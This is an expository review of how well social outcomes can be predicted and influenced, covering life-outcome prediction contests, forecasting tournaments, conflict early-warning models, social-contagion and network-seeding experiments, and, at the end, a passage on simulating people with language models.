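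For many policies, predictive accuracy is the wrong test of a model. Suppose tutoring raises grades by 0.2 points on average, and grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If half of the children receive tutoring, knowing which half explains only 2% of the variation in grades. A model with an R-squared of 0.02 would do badly in a prediction contest, yet a school could rely on it when deciding whether to pay for tutors. An agency that wants to identify which children will fail does need accurate predictions for each child.

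Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organisers' six outcomes were unusually difficult to predict. For *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. These results come from half of the families, and the team is keeping the other half for a final check.

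Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The R-squared was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes change slowly, so earlier values predict later ones well. Even predicting height did not require machine learning, since a model that used only the child's sex and height ranking at age nine did as well as the selected model. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median score of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child.

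### Why the predictions missed

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose many of these families because the child's grades were far above or below the winning prediction. The lead interviewers did not know how each child's grades compared with that prediction.

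A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a stable early childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. Data from her first nine years could not have included his death. Charles attended an online school, and during the term covered by the survey he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a four-point scale, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother made him work upstairs again. Lola's average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, and the survey had no question about that kind of help.

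Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X)-E(Y\mid X))^2\big]$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is everything recorded about the child, and *f̂* is the model. The first term on the right, irreducible error, comes from differences in outcome between children with identical records. The second, learning error, comes from the gap between the model's prediction and the average outcome for such children. Suppose two children have identical records and finish with grades of 2 and 4. The best possible prediction for both is 3, which has an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 is learning error that a better model could remove.

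More data may improve predictions less than expected. Adding families reduces only the learning error, while adding variables reduces the irreducible error but gives the model more to learn. With 1,000 variables, a model that allows each pair to interact has 500,500 numbers to estimate, but the contest's training data covered only 2,121 families.

The interviews do not show how much of the error came from each source. People looking back can nearly always find a reason for a bad year, and other children lose a parent without failing at school. But the model plainly leaves out any death or change of routine after age nine, and six years is a long time to assume that nothing new will affect a child's life.

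### Births in the Netherlands

A few thousand families may be too few to predict life outcomes well. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested this with Dutch government registers, which cover the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* describes a contest in which 147 researchers used information up to 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some worked with a survey, and a smaller group also used the registers.

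The organisers scored entries with the F1 measure,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of predicted parents who did have a child and *R* is the share of actual new parents whom the model identified. A model gets a high score only if both shares are high.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
| F1 of a simple model using age, partner, education and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
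| F1 of a model using only people's stated plans for children | not available | 0.64 |
| F1 of the best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Share of predicted parents who had a child (best entry) | 55% | 91% |
| Share of new parents identified (best entry) | 64% | 66% |

The improvement over the simple demographic model looks larger than it is. That model predicted a birth only when it put the chance above 50%, which is rare when about 15% of people have a child. Several teams had instead tuned their cut-off to raise their F1 score. Predictions based on whether people said they intended to have a child are a fairer baseline, and only 38% of the survey entries beat them.

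Predictions from the survey scored better than those from the registers partly because more of the people in the survey had a child. After the organisers corrected for this, the survey's best score fell to between 0.63 and 0.68. But the register model still had the larger squared error on the same group of people. Its accuracy hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training cases, so a shortage of people was not the main problem.

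Chance also limits how well any model can predict births. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which chance affected only how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. Age, partnership and firm intentions determined everything else. Even a model given all the relevant facts about these people scored only 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best contest entries scored well below that. Part of the gap must come from missing information, and part from chance events that the simulation left out, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

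Two of the register entries used methods that had attracted a lot of attention. One adapted life2vec, a model trained on the life histories of six million Danes, and the other fine-tuned a language model on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner, which combined many decision trees. These entries date from 2024, and later language models may do better, but no model has access to intentions that were never recorded.

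Results from a single team can look much more impressive. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called *LifeSentence* on about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given someone's history up to a random point, it correctly predicted both the next recorded event and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best of the other methods they tried. For the type of event alone, the figures were 61.6% and 58.2%, so nearly all the improvement was in the timing. Liu and colleagues chose the task and built the competing models themselves. Many of the events, such as the end of military service, also follow a timetable. An open contest on the same data would show how much of the advantage remains when other people try to beat the model.

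A city can plan its maternity wards without knowing who will have a child. If 100,000 people each have a 15% chance, independently of one another, the expected number of new parents is 15,000, and the total will usually be within about 1.5% of that. Individual luck averages out across so many people, but the effect of a housing slump or an epidemic does not, because it changes everyone's chances at once.

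### Twelve social trends

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a large group of social scientists, tested forecasts of social trends in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Teams received monthly American data from January 2017 onwards for up to 12 measures: life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and six measures of racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the remaining six months.

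The series have different units, so the organisers used the mean absolute scaled error:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

The numerator is the forecasts' average error over the *H* months of the forecast. The denominator is the average change from one month to the next in the *n* months of past data. If support for a party usually moves by 2 points a month and the forecasts miss by 5, the score is 2.5. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means that the average error equals the average monthly change in the past data.

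A score above 1 does not necessarily mean a forecast was bad, because forecasting ten months ahead is harder than forecasting one, and the past changes in the score's denominator came largely from calmer years. A better test is whether the teams beat simple methods over the same months. The organisers used three: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest figure and adds random changes like those of the past), and a straight line fitted to past data.

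In the first tournament, the teams' forecasts were clearly better than all three methods for only one series, people's stated views on gender and careers. In the second, they were better for five, all measures of racial or gender bias, but their errors for polarisation were about twice those of the straight-line forecast. The organisers also asked 802 members of the public to forecast the first 12 months. The scientists beat the public on four series and were no better on the other eight.

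Teams that used past data were more accurate than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, which did no better than the public. Simpler statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams also did better if they had members who had published on the topic or had entered forecasting tournaments before, but the teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy. All these differences were small, and together the teams' methods and backgrounds explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy, so a government could not use them to pick out a reliable forecaster.

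The pandemic made the tournaments a severe and possibly unfair test of social science. Many series jumped in the summer of 2020 and then moved back towards their old levels. Forecasters had started from the latest figures, so in the first tournament their average error was higher for the first six months (3.16) than for the last six (2.59), the reverse of the usual pattern. Teams that entered both tournaments cut their error for the same final months from 2.54 to 1.99 after seeing the early pandemic data. The assumption of stable relationships had failed, and the new data partly corrected the resulting errors. Newcomers did as well as teams that had seen the results of their earlier forecasts, which suggests that the improvement came from the new data rather than the feedback.

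Several of the series also measured their outcomes only indirectly. The organisers estimated life satisfaction from the words people used on Twitter, and took the measures of bias from volunteers who visited a research website. A team that was right about prejudice in America could still miss the measured value if it misjudged who would visit the site that month. Indirect measurement cannot be the main explanation for the poor results, though, because support for the parties came from good national polls and was among the hardest series to forecast.

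A ministry that needed a forecast of public attitudes in 2020 would have lost little accuracy by extrapolating from past figures instead of asking social scientists. It is still unknown whether social scientists do better in ordinary years, but the organisers could find out by repeating the tournament.

### Civil war and unrest

Governments also want warnings of events that happen in only a few countries each year. In 1994 the Central Intelligence Agency began funding a group of academics, now called the Political Instability Task Force, to forecast civil wars, mass killings and collapses of government. The model that Jack Goldstone and colleagues published for the group in 2010 uses only four variables: a country's type of government, its infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. Partial democracies with bitterly divided factions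 have the highest risk. Two years in advance, the model was over 80% accurate at distinguishing countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable.

That figure sounds like a dependable alarm, but most of the alarms would be false. Suppose there are 160 countries, instability begins in three of them in a given year, and the model classes 80% of these onsets and 80% of the other countries correctly. It then raises 2.4 true alarms on average, along with false ones for 20% of the 157 other countries, or 31.4. The share of alarms that are true is

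$$\frac{0.8\times 3}{0.8\times 3+0.2\times 157}=\frac{2.4}{33.8}\approx 7\%$$

A forecaster who never issued a warning would be right about 98% of countries but would miss every country that needed one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events.

The way researchers choose their cases can hide the problem. The task force compared each onset with three similar countries that had stayed stable. In such a sample, the same model would raise four true alarms for every three false ones, so 57% of its alarms would be true. Gary King and Langche Zeng examined the group's earlier work in 2001 and found that errors of method, including a failure to correct for this kind of sampling, had led it to overstate both the risks and its accuracy. They also thought the group's data were the best available, and showed how to make the corrections.

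An alarm that is right 7% of the time can still be useful. In the example, the risk in countries without an alarm is about 0.5%, so the risk in countries with one is roughly fifteen times as high. Suppose a diplomatic mission costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of preventing an impending war, and that a war does $1 billion of damage. Sending missions to all 34 countries on the list would prevent, on average, about $7 million of damage for each million spent. The same evidence would not come close to justifying evacuating embassies or sending troops.

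In 2020 Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues found that the model's accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone's team had used to test it, and had been relatively poor since. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which began in autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, explained only part of the decline. The causes of instability seem to change over the decades, so a model that assumes these relationships are stable can predict held-out years well and still fail later.

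A model can also rank countries well by their risk of conflict but get the global trend wrong. In 2013 Håvard Hegre and colleagues published forecasts of internal armed conflict up to 2050. In a test on 2007–2009, their model assigned a higher risk to a country with a conflict than to a country without one 94% of the time. It did this well largely because a country at war one year will probably be at war the next. The researchers expected the share of countries with a conflict to fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050, but the number of conflicts rose over the following decade.

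Hegre also leads ViEWS, a conflict early-warning system based in Sweden and Norway, which has held two contests. In the first, teams forecast the monthly change in deaths from fighting that involved a government in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. A combination of the entries was more accurate than the average entry. But a forecast of no change anywhere beat every model on the measure the organisers had designed for the contest, which rewarded getting both the size and the direction of a change right.

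Johannes Bracher and colleagues explained in 2023 that this was partly due to the measure, which often gives forecasters a better score for predicting less change than they expect. To take a simpler case, suppose forecasts are scored by their average error, and deaths in a country have an 80% chance of staying level and a 20% chance of rising by 100. Forecasting no change gives an average error of 20, while forecasting the expected rise of 20 gives an average error of 32, so the forecast that gives no warning of a rise scores better. For the second contest, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, the organisers asked for the probability of each possible number of deaths. An aid agency can use these probabilities to see a small chance of disaster that a single number would hide.

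The most famous forecast of unrest in a rich country was the work of one person. In 2010 Peter Turchin, who had moved from ecology to the study of history, wrote in *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. His theory combines falling living standards, competition among too many would-be members of the elite, and a weak state. He measures the pressure with a product:

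$$\Psi = \text{mass discontent}\times\text{elite competition}\times\text{state weakness}$$

The factors multiply, so if each one rises by 25%, the pressure nearly doubles. Turchin also pointed to outbreaks of American violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another around 2020.

In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of news reports and found that demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States and several western European countries. Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast ten years ahead, when few others expected such a rise, but it is weak evidence for his model. He gave no probability, didn't specify what level of unrest would have counted as failure, and was one of the two people who judged the result. Protests also increased in much of the rest of the world, so a shared cause outside the model, such as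 the spread of smartphones, may have contributed. Three past peaks are also too few to establish a cycle. A stronger test would be to publish the measure for 50 countries, predict which should become more violent, and compare the forecasts with each country's recent trend.

### Artificial societies with hidden rules

In all these contests, nobody knows the true causes of what happened, so researchers cannot tell whether a good prediction rests on a correct explanation. DARPA, the American military's research agency, avoided this problem by paying four teams to build artificial societies. It then asked other teams to study the societies without seeing their rules. These teams could request surveys and experiments, as they would in a real country. They had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen next, and prescribe policies to reach a stated goal. The exercise ran in three phases,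 and the societies became more complex in the last.

Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), who evaluated the programme, report its results in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science*. The table shows the scores from the final phase, with the University of Chicago's team first and the Johns Hopkins team second.

| Artificial society | True causal links found | Predictions in the accepted range | Prescriptions in the accepted range |
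|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | 17% / 15% | 32% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| Financial governance | 15% / 15% | 50% / 75% | 33% / 83% |
| Disaster response | 7% / 16% | 44% / 31% | 83% / 66% |
| Geopolitical conflict | 11% / 13% | not scored | not scored |

The teams found few of the causal links, and at least two-thirds of the links they proposed were false. The evaluators could not score the other two tests in the conflict simulation because the simulation had a fault. Elsewhere the teams often did better at prescribing than at predicting, but the questions and accepted ranges differed between the two tasks, so the prescriptions may have been easier to get right.

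Finding more of the causes had no clear effect on the teams' predictions or prescriptions. This is only weak evidence that explanation is unnecessary, because each of those tests had just 18 scored results and no team understood any society well. More data did not reliably help either. When a third team repeated its first-phase analysis with all the data the simulations had produced, it found more of the causes in the disaster society but did worse on financial governance.

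*Does big data serve policy* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the Chicago team's mistakes. The team took a variable labelled "has Child" to mean that the simulated town had families, when it meant only that a resident had higher expenses. They assumed that residents looked for friends like themselves, but residents chose places they liked and met similar people there. They never discovered the rules for eating, which were crucial to how disease spread. In the conflict society, they assumed that people's aims were fixed, when they changed with circumstances. Graziul and colleagues believe that talking to the inhabitants would have corrected several of these errors, but simulated people cannot be interviewed because they can give no answers beyond the recorded data.

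The researchers' most advanced methods did not always perform best. Neural networks designed for data on social contacts never predicted the spread of disease as well as the equations of the basic epidemic model. It later emerged that the builders of the simulation had used similar equations to generate the disease. A method that fits the hidden rules has an advantage that researchers cannot count on in a real epidemic.

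Partial knowledge was sometimes enough for a good policy. One task was to choose 200 residents of the simulated town who would end up with the most friends each if left alone together for 30 days. The Chicago team chose its group without having worked out how residents made friends. A random group averaged 5.05 friends. The team tried a group with the town's mix of ages, education and incomes, which averaged 6.15, and a group of people who lived near one another, which averaged 6.36. Choosing clusters of homes whose residents already had many friends raised the average to 15.04. The team's final choice, a slight variation on this, averaged 14.10.

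The team could try out four groups before making its final choice, and the first three would have made poor policies. A government that understands its society no better also needs trials, but it cannot undo each one and start again, so it has to try the policy on some people or places first and compare them with others.

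## Experiments on social influence and networks

A comparison between people who get a new policy and people who don't works well only if the two groups don't influence each other. If half the families in a village learn to purify their water, they may tell the other half how, and the comparison will then understate the effect of the lessons. Researchers who study social influence therefore assign whole villages, or separate copies of a website, to different treatments, which requires many people. Watts (2014) notes in *Computational Social Science* that even a single market for songs involves hundreds or thousands of people, too many for a physical laboratory, and that the web made such experiments possible.

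### The Music Lab

The best-known of these experiments is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Most of its 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers and young adults. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts started at zero in every world.

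The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across the 28 possible pairs of worlds:

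$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}\right|$$

Here *m* is the share of downloads that song *i* received in world *j* or *k*. If a song gets 2% of the downloads in four worlds and 6% in the other four, its unpredictability is about 2.3 percentage points. Shares would vary somewhat by chance even if nobody copied anyone, because each world had only about 20 downloads per song. The researchers therefore repeatedly split the independent group in half at random and measured how much the halves differed.

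In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The songs' shares also varied more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

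The random assignment makes this strong evidence that copying matters. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker, because 36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second. People may also click on whatever is at the top of a list, regardless of how popular it is.

Small differences grow when people copy one another, a process sociologists call cumulative advantage. Suppose two equally good songs each start with one download, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener makes the downloads 2 to 1, so the second has a two-thirds chance of picking the leader. After 100 listeners, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, and there is a 79% chance that more than 60 of them picked the same song. If the listeners had tossed coins instead, the chance would be under 4%. The shares eventually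 settle down, so anyone who sees only one run of this process could easily conclude that the winning song was better.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed people false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. They report in *Leading the Herd Astray* that most songs became popular or unpopular in line with their false ranking, as Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy would suggest. But the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity, so quality still had some effect.

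A model that assumes people choose independently can therefore identify the worst options but not the winner. A health department that asks 1,000 people separately which of ten slogans they prefer will learn which ones to drop. To find out how much the others' success depends on luck, it would have to release them in several towns with little contact between them.

### Predicting what spreads online

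The Music Lab had few participants per world and no advertising, so a forecaster with far more data might do better in a real market. Martin, Hofman and colleagues tested this in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), using 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They fitted their models to the first three weeks and predicted how many times users would share each post from the last week, using only information available before the post appeared.

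| Information used | R-squared |
|---|---|
| The content, including how often people had shared the same link before | under 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| The same facts plus how often people had shared the user's earlier posts | 0.42 |
| The best result, on posts with complete information | 0.48 |

A user's past success alone predicted how far a post would spread almost as well as all the predictors combined. Martin and colleagues took this to suggest that much of the remaining error was due to chance. To estimate how much, they simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which posts spread like a disease, and started each post 1,000 times from the same account. When all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew everything except the luck of each run could reach an R-squared of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by only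 15% around a typical value, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact infectiousness. The more infectious posts occasionally spread very widely, and it was impossible to tell in advance which ones would.

These limits apply to Twitter only if the simulation represents it accurately, which it may not. The measure squares the errors, so a few very widely shared posts dominate it. The descriptions of content were also crude, mainly a topic, a website and a spam score. A current language model could learn much more from the post itself, but its predictions would still be subject to chance in who sees a post and passes it on.

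These forecasts are more useful for large numbers of posts than for single posts. In an earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues cite, the model explained only a third of the variation between individual posts, but its predictions were very accurate on average. An agency that sends out a thousand messages can therefore estimate their total reach fairly well without knowing which ones will spread widely.

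### Why similar friends do not prove influence

Most data on friends come from observation rather than experiments. Friends tend to vote, dress and eat alike, but observational data generally can't show whether this is because they influence one another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with the parental question "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because they both love thrills and became friends for that reason, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is falling down. Holding Joey back would help to stop Ian only in the first case.

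The tendency to befriend similar people, called homophily, can look exactly like influence. Suppose half the students at a school are thrill-seekers, who make friends only with one another. Eighty per cent of the thrill-seekers take up climbing, compared with 20% of the other students, and nobody influences anybody. A student whose friend climbs is probably a thrill-seeker, so has a 68% chance of climbing (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). For a student whose friend doesn't climb, the chance is 32%. A researcher who cannot measure thrill-seeking might conclude that having a friend who climbs roughly doubles a student's chance of taking it up. But if a head teacher acted on this conclusion and talked one student out of climbing, it would have no effect on the others.

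Shalizi and Thomas proved that when a hidden trait affects people's friendships and their behaviour, observation alone cannot separate influence from similarity. Following people for years does not help unless the researcher measures the hidden trait or makes strong assumptions about how it works. Shared surroundings cause a similar problem, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. If a fast-food restaurant opens near two friends, for example, both may gain weight.

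### The dispute over obesity

In 2007 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler published a study suggesting that obesity spreads between friends. They used records from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families from a Massachusetts town since 1948. So that its staff could trace participants who moved, the study had asked them to name a close friend. From these records and others on relatives, Christakis and Fowler reconstructed a network of 12,067 people over 32 years. They estimated how much a person's risk of becoming obese rose if a friend became obese:

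| Who named whom as a friend | Increase in the person's risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each named the other | 171% | 59% to 326% |
| Only the person named the friend | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| Only the friend named the person | 13% | about −28% to 68% |

Christakis and Fowler's (2007) main argument for influence was that a person's obesity was more strongly associated with that of friends the person had named than with that of people who had named the person as a friend. A shared cause, such as a new restaurant, should affect both friends equally, whoever named whom, but people are more likely to copy someone they look up to. To account for homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people, they included the friend's earlier obesity in the model. They also found that obesity was associated between people up to three steps apart in the network.

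In *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, Lyons (2010) argued that the figures of 57% and 13% are too uncertain to tell apart, since each lies within the other's interval. He also argued that adjusting for the friend's earlier obesity did not properly control for homophily. Similarity alone could produce the pattern in the table, he argued, because people who name each other are probably the most alike. Shalizi and Thomas supported this last point by simulating a network with homophily but no influence, in which the statistical association between friends still depended on who had named whom.

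Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) also challenged the obesity study in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*. They applied similar methods to several thousand American teenagers and found apparent social effects even on height, which friends cannot pass on. According to *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?*, the apparent effects on acne and headaches shrank towards zero once Cohen-Cole and Fletcher allowed for differences between schools. According to the same paper, none of the critiques of the obesity study has convinced everyone.

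Christakis and Fowler (2011), in *Social Contagion Theory*, conceded that their model assumes no unmeasured causes, and that controlling for a friend's earlier weight does not account for shared surroundings or hidden traits that change over time. They argued that their methods do not detect influence everywhere, since they found none between neighbours for obesity and none at all for health screening. This is somewhat reassuring, but people choose their friends more carefully than their neighbours, so homophily would produce the same difference between friends and neighbours.

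The critics showed that the Framingham records are not enough to determine whether obesity spreads between people. The question matters for policy because, if weight loss spreads, a clinic that helps one patient also helps that patient's friends, and its programme does more good than its own records show. But these data are not a sound basis for a health department to estimate that extra benefit.

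Experiments can measure influence directly. On the day of the November 2010 US elections, Fowler and colleagues randomly assigned 61 million Facebook users to see a reminder to vote, the same reminder with pictures of friends who said they had voted, or nothing. Adding the pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, a much smaller effect than the similarity between friends would suggest.

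### Choosing whom to approach first

If people influence one another, an agency that can afford to teach only a few villagers should choose those who will pass on what they learn. Simulations suggested choosing the people with the most friends, who also catch diseases early in epidemic models. But finding them means asking every villager about their friends, which is slow and expensive.

The friend-nomination method avoids this by picking people at random and asking each to name a friend. This tends to reach popular people because more people can name them. In a village of five, for example, Ana might be friends with Ben, Cora, Dan and Eva, while Ben and Cora are also friends with each other. Ana has four friends, Ben and Cora have two each, and Dan and Eva have one each, so the average is two. Picking a villager at random gives a 20% chance of choosing Ana. If that villager then names a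 friend at random, the chance of reaching Ana rises to 60%, because Dan and Eva always name her and Ben and Cora name her half the time. The person named has 3.1 friends on average.

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, compared three ways of choosing the first people to receive a health product, in a study of 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 participants. In 30 of the villages, they introduced multivitamins, chlorine for purifying water, or both. They gave each product to 5% of the people, chosen at random, by friend nomination, or by how many villagers had named them as a contact. They used each method in nine villages for each product. The chosen people also received tickets to give to others, who could exchange them for the same product at a local shop. Anyone who exchanged a ticket received more to give away.

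Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the vitamin tickets under friend nomination, 66.2% under random choice and 61.0% when the team started with the most popular people. Friend nomination raised redemption by 8 percentage points over random choice, a relative gain of 12%. The team reported no such gain for chlorine. Each method was tested in only nine villages, and one helpful shopkeeper could affect a whole village's total. Redeeming a ticket also doesn't prove that anyone took the vitamins.

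Choosing the most popular people worked poorly, even though they had more than twice as many contacts as people chosen at random. This is probably because popular people tend to befriend one another and end up telling the same neighbours. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) reached a similar conclusion from three studies, finding that targeting people with many ties may fail when those people are clustered together. Connections matter, as the simulations showed, but counting each person's connections separately ignores the overlap.

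A much larger Honduran trial followed, with 24,702 people in 176 villages. In Airoldi and Christakis (2024), *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and the care of young children. The researchers varied how they chose the households and what share of each village they chose, from none to all. About two years after the first survey, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among all participants, including those the health workers had not visited.

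Friend nomination was clearly more efficient than random choice for 34 of the 117 outcomes. For those 34, the share of households that needed lessons to match villages where every household had them was 7.4 percentage points lower on average than with random choice, or about seven fewer households in a village of a hundred. Some lessons also reached friends of friends, and knowledge spread more easily than practices.

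This saving is less certain than it looks, because "matching" meant only that the researchers could not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the results were equal. Lyons had made the same criticism of the obesity study. For 84 of the outcomes, the lessons had no detectable effect even on the households that were taught, so teaching a few households could hardly do worse than teaching them all. The other 33 outcomes are a better test. Friend nomination was more efficient for 12 of them, with an average saving of 12.3 percentage points. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only the households that had received at least 15 visits, it was more efficient for 27 of the 33, but the average saving fell to 5.0 points.

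In India, Abhijit Banerjee, Arun Chandrasekhar, Esther Duflo and Matthew Jackson asked villagers who was good at spreading news. In 213 villages in the state of Karnataka, they told a few people about a free raffle that anyone could enter by phone. They received an average of 8.1 calls per village where they told random people, and 11.7 where they told people whom villagers recommended. In 521 villages in Haryana, they spread word of monthly vaccination clinics in the same two ways, and 22% more children were vaccinated each month in the villages with recommended messengers.

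Banerjee and a larger team reported in 2021 that, in the Haryana programme, combining recommended messengers with text-message reminders increased vaccinations per dollar by about 9% over the existing service. Adding rewards for parents produced far more vaccinations, 44% above the existing service, but each one cost more.

### Adding a few more people at random

Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi questioned the value of careful targeting. They proved that, for some common models of spreading and large classes of random networks, starting with slightly more people chosen at random reaches at least as many people as starting with the best possible group. They found the same in simulations on several real networks.

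Suppose that 60% of the people in a village belong to one large connected group, the rest keep to themselves, and news always spreads to everyone in the group once one member hears it. An expert with a complete map of the network tells one person in the group, and 60% of the village finds out. An official without a map tells four people at random. The chance that all four are outside the group is 0.4⁴, or under 3%, so the official nearly always does as well as the expert, but has to tell three more people.

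This result depends on two conditions. The news must have enough time to travel, since a well-placed person reaches more people in the first few days, and hearing it once must be enough. Some behaviour spreads only when several friends take it up, a pattern researchers call complex contagion. If farmers try a new planting method only after two friends have done so, four farmers scattered at random may persuade nobody. Lori Beaman and colleagues found evidence of this in a trial in 200 villages in Malawi, published in 2021. Farmers often needed to learn from more than one person, and without careful targeting the new method could fail to spread at all.

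Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, used a nationwide marketing experiment to test whether friends reinforce each other's influence. They randomly arranged for people to have either one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. If one friend persuaded 10% of people, two friends acting independently would persuade 19% (1 − 0.9²), so a higher figure would indicate reinforcement. They found reinforcement, even for a product as simple as mobile data.

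When reinforcement matters, starting with people who know each other can help. In *Algorithms for seeding social networks*, Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2023) compared ways of promoting iron-fortified salt to women in 50 residential buildings in Mumbai. Friend nomination and approaching pairs of friends together both increased its use.

Whether an agency should target particular people or approach more people depends on what it is spreading and how much each extra person costs to reach. On the most favourable Honduran figures, friend nomination had the same effect as approaching about 12 more households per hundred. At 22 visits per household, asking each randomly chosen household to name a friend would save over 260 visits. For a text message about a vaccination clinic, which people need to hear only once, texting 12 more households would be cheaper than asking for names.

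## Tests of people simulated by language models

The larger Honduran trial took 22 months of household visits to compare two ways of choosing whom to teach. With simulated villagers, a researcher could compare fifty ways in an afternoon and test harmful policies without harming anyone. Since the early 2020s, many researchers have tried to simulate people with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it written by people arguing, complaining or explaining themselves. A modeller who uses one doesn't have to write rules for how people behave, such as how a worried tenant answers a landlord's letter.

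### Building a simulated person

The modeller starts with a profile of a person, which may be a line of demographic facts, a set of survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. If the profile describes a real individual, researchers call the simulated person a digital twin. To simulate a survey, the modeller only needs to put the profile, a question and some instructions into a prompt, which is the text the language model receives. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) uses a template that describes the model as a survey participant, includes the person's background and earlier answers, and requests the response that this specific person would probably give.

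A simulated person who lives through several days also needs a memory, because a language model retains nothing from one prompt to the next. Joon Sung Park and colleagues worked out an influential design in *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes an imaginary town of 25 residents called Smallville, run on GPT-3.5. The program kept a diary for each resident. Before each action, it scored every entry in the diary:

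$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The program then put the entries with the highest scores into the prompt. The language model rated the importance of each event, low for making a bed and high for a break-up. Relevance measured how close the entry's meaning was to the current situation. If someone asks a resident about the weekend, yesterday's party invitation scores well on recency, importance and relevance, while this morning's breakfast scores well only on recency. Now and then the program also had the model draw general conclusions from recent entries and plan the resident's day.

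As in an ordinary agent-based model, the modeller still has to supply an environment, such as places, prices and laws, and to set rules for who meets whom, in what order, and what each person can see.

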